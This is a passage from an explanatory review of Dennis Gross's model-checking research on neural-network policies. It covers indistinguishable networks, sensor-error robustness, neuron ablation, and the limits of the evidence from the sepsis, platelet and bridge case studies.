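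The calculation is exact for a policy trained on a simulator with the same noise, but only approximate for real hardware, because nobody knows the device's noise exactly. It also needs a matrix with 2ⁿ rows and columns for n qubits, or about a million entries for ten qubits and a trillion for twenty. The method therefore suits only circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate.

### Networks that the chain cannot tell apart

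Very different networks can induce the same chain. In the simplest case, they differ only in states that neither policy reaches. For example, suppose two robots always choose the detour, but on the ledge one would go back and the other would jump. Their chains are identical, and neither robot ever falls. But if an operator put them on the ledge, the first would fall with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.7.

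Two networks can also choose the same action in every state and still differ internally. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. Gross considers it an advantage that such changes don't affect the model checking result, which depends only on what the network computes.

Ignoring internal differences between networks is less of an advantage when those differences would matter later. Suppose the ledge produces an input of 0.25. One network sends the robot back for any value below 0.5, the other for any value below 0.3. Both induce the same chain, in which the robot falls with probability 0.111. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the first network still sends the robot back, but the second makes it jump, and its probability of falling rises to 0.14. The original chain does not show this difference, but an analyst can find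 it by building the sensor error into the observation function and checking both networks again. The remapping test on the bridge policy works in the same way.

Gross suggests switching off a neuron that a language model wrote for a particular rule, then checking which properties fail. If the fuel requirement fails without the neuron, the network depends on that neuron to meet it.

### How strong the evidence is

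Dennis Gross wrote five of the six studies alone and co-wrote the sixth. All six use COOL-MC or extend its construction, so a mistake in the shared code could affect every one of them. Gross also both develops the tool and interprets its results. The code is public, so another group could easily repeat the checks, but none of the papers reports that any group has done so.

Some independent evidence supports the calculations. The hand calculation for Frozen Lake agrees with the 2022 and 2026 papers. Working separately from Gross, Shao checked the chains of table-based policies with PRISM, and Hudák and colleagues found that simulated networks and their model-checked controllers mostly had similar values. This work suggests that the construction is sound, but it doesn't test Gross's conclusions about sepsis, platelets or bridges.

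Those conclusions rest on one trained network per task. Another training run could produce a network without the bias towards bridge 1, so the findings apply to these particular networks and not to the training method. None of the three case studies compares its main result with a simulated estimate of the same probability, although that would be an easy way to test both programs.

The environment models are a larger weakness. Gross adapted the platelet model from earlier research and demand in one Dutch region, and he cut off the demand distribution at 20 units a day. Most of the bridge model's numbers are invented. The sepsis model is the best grounded in data, but the records date from 2001 to 2012, and its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. No one has compared the probabilities computed from any of these models with what happened in a hospital, a blood bank or a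 road network.

The usual argument for checking only the induced chain is that the whole MDP is too large. The three case studies also do not test this argument, since Storm solved each MDP. Games such as the collision task and the Pokémon battle are better examples, because only the chain fitted into memory. A practical task where only the chain fits, with a model that someone other than the tool's author has compared with real data, would be much stronger evidence.
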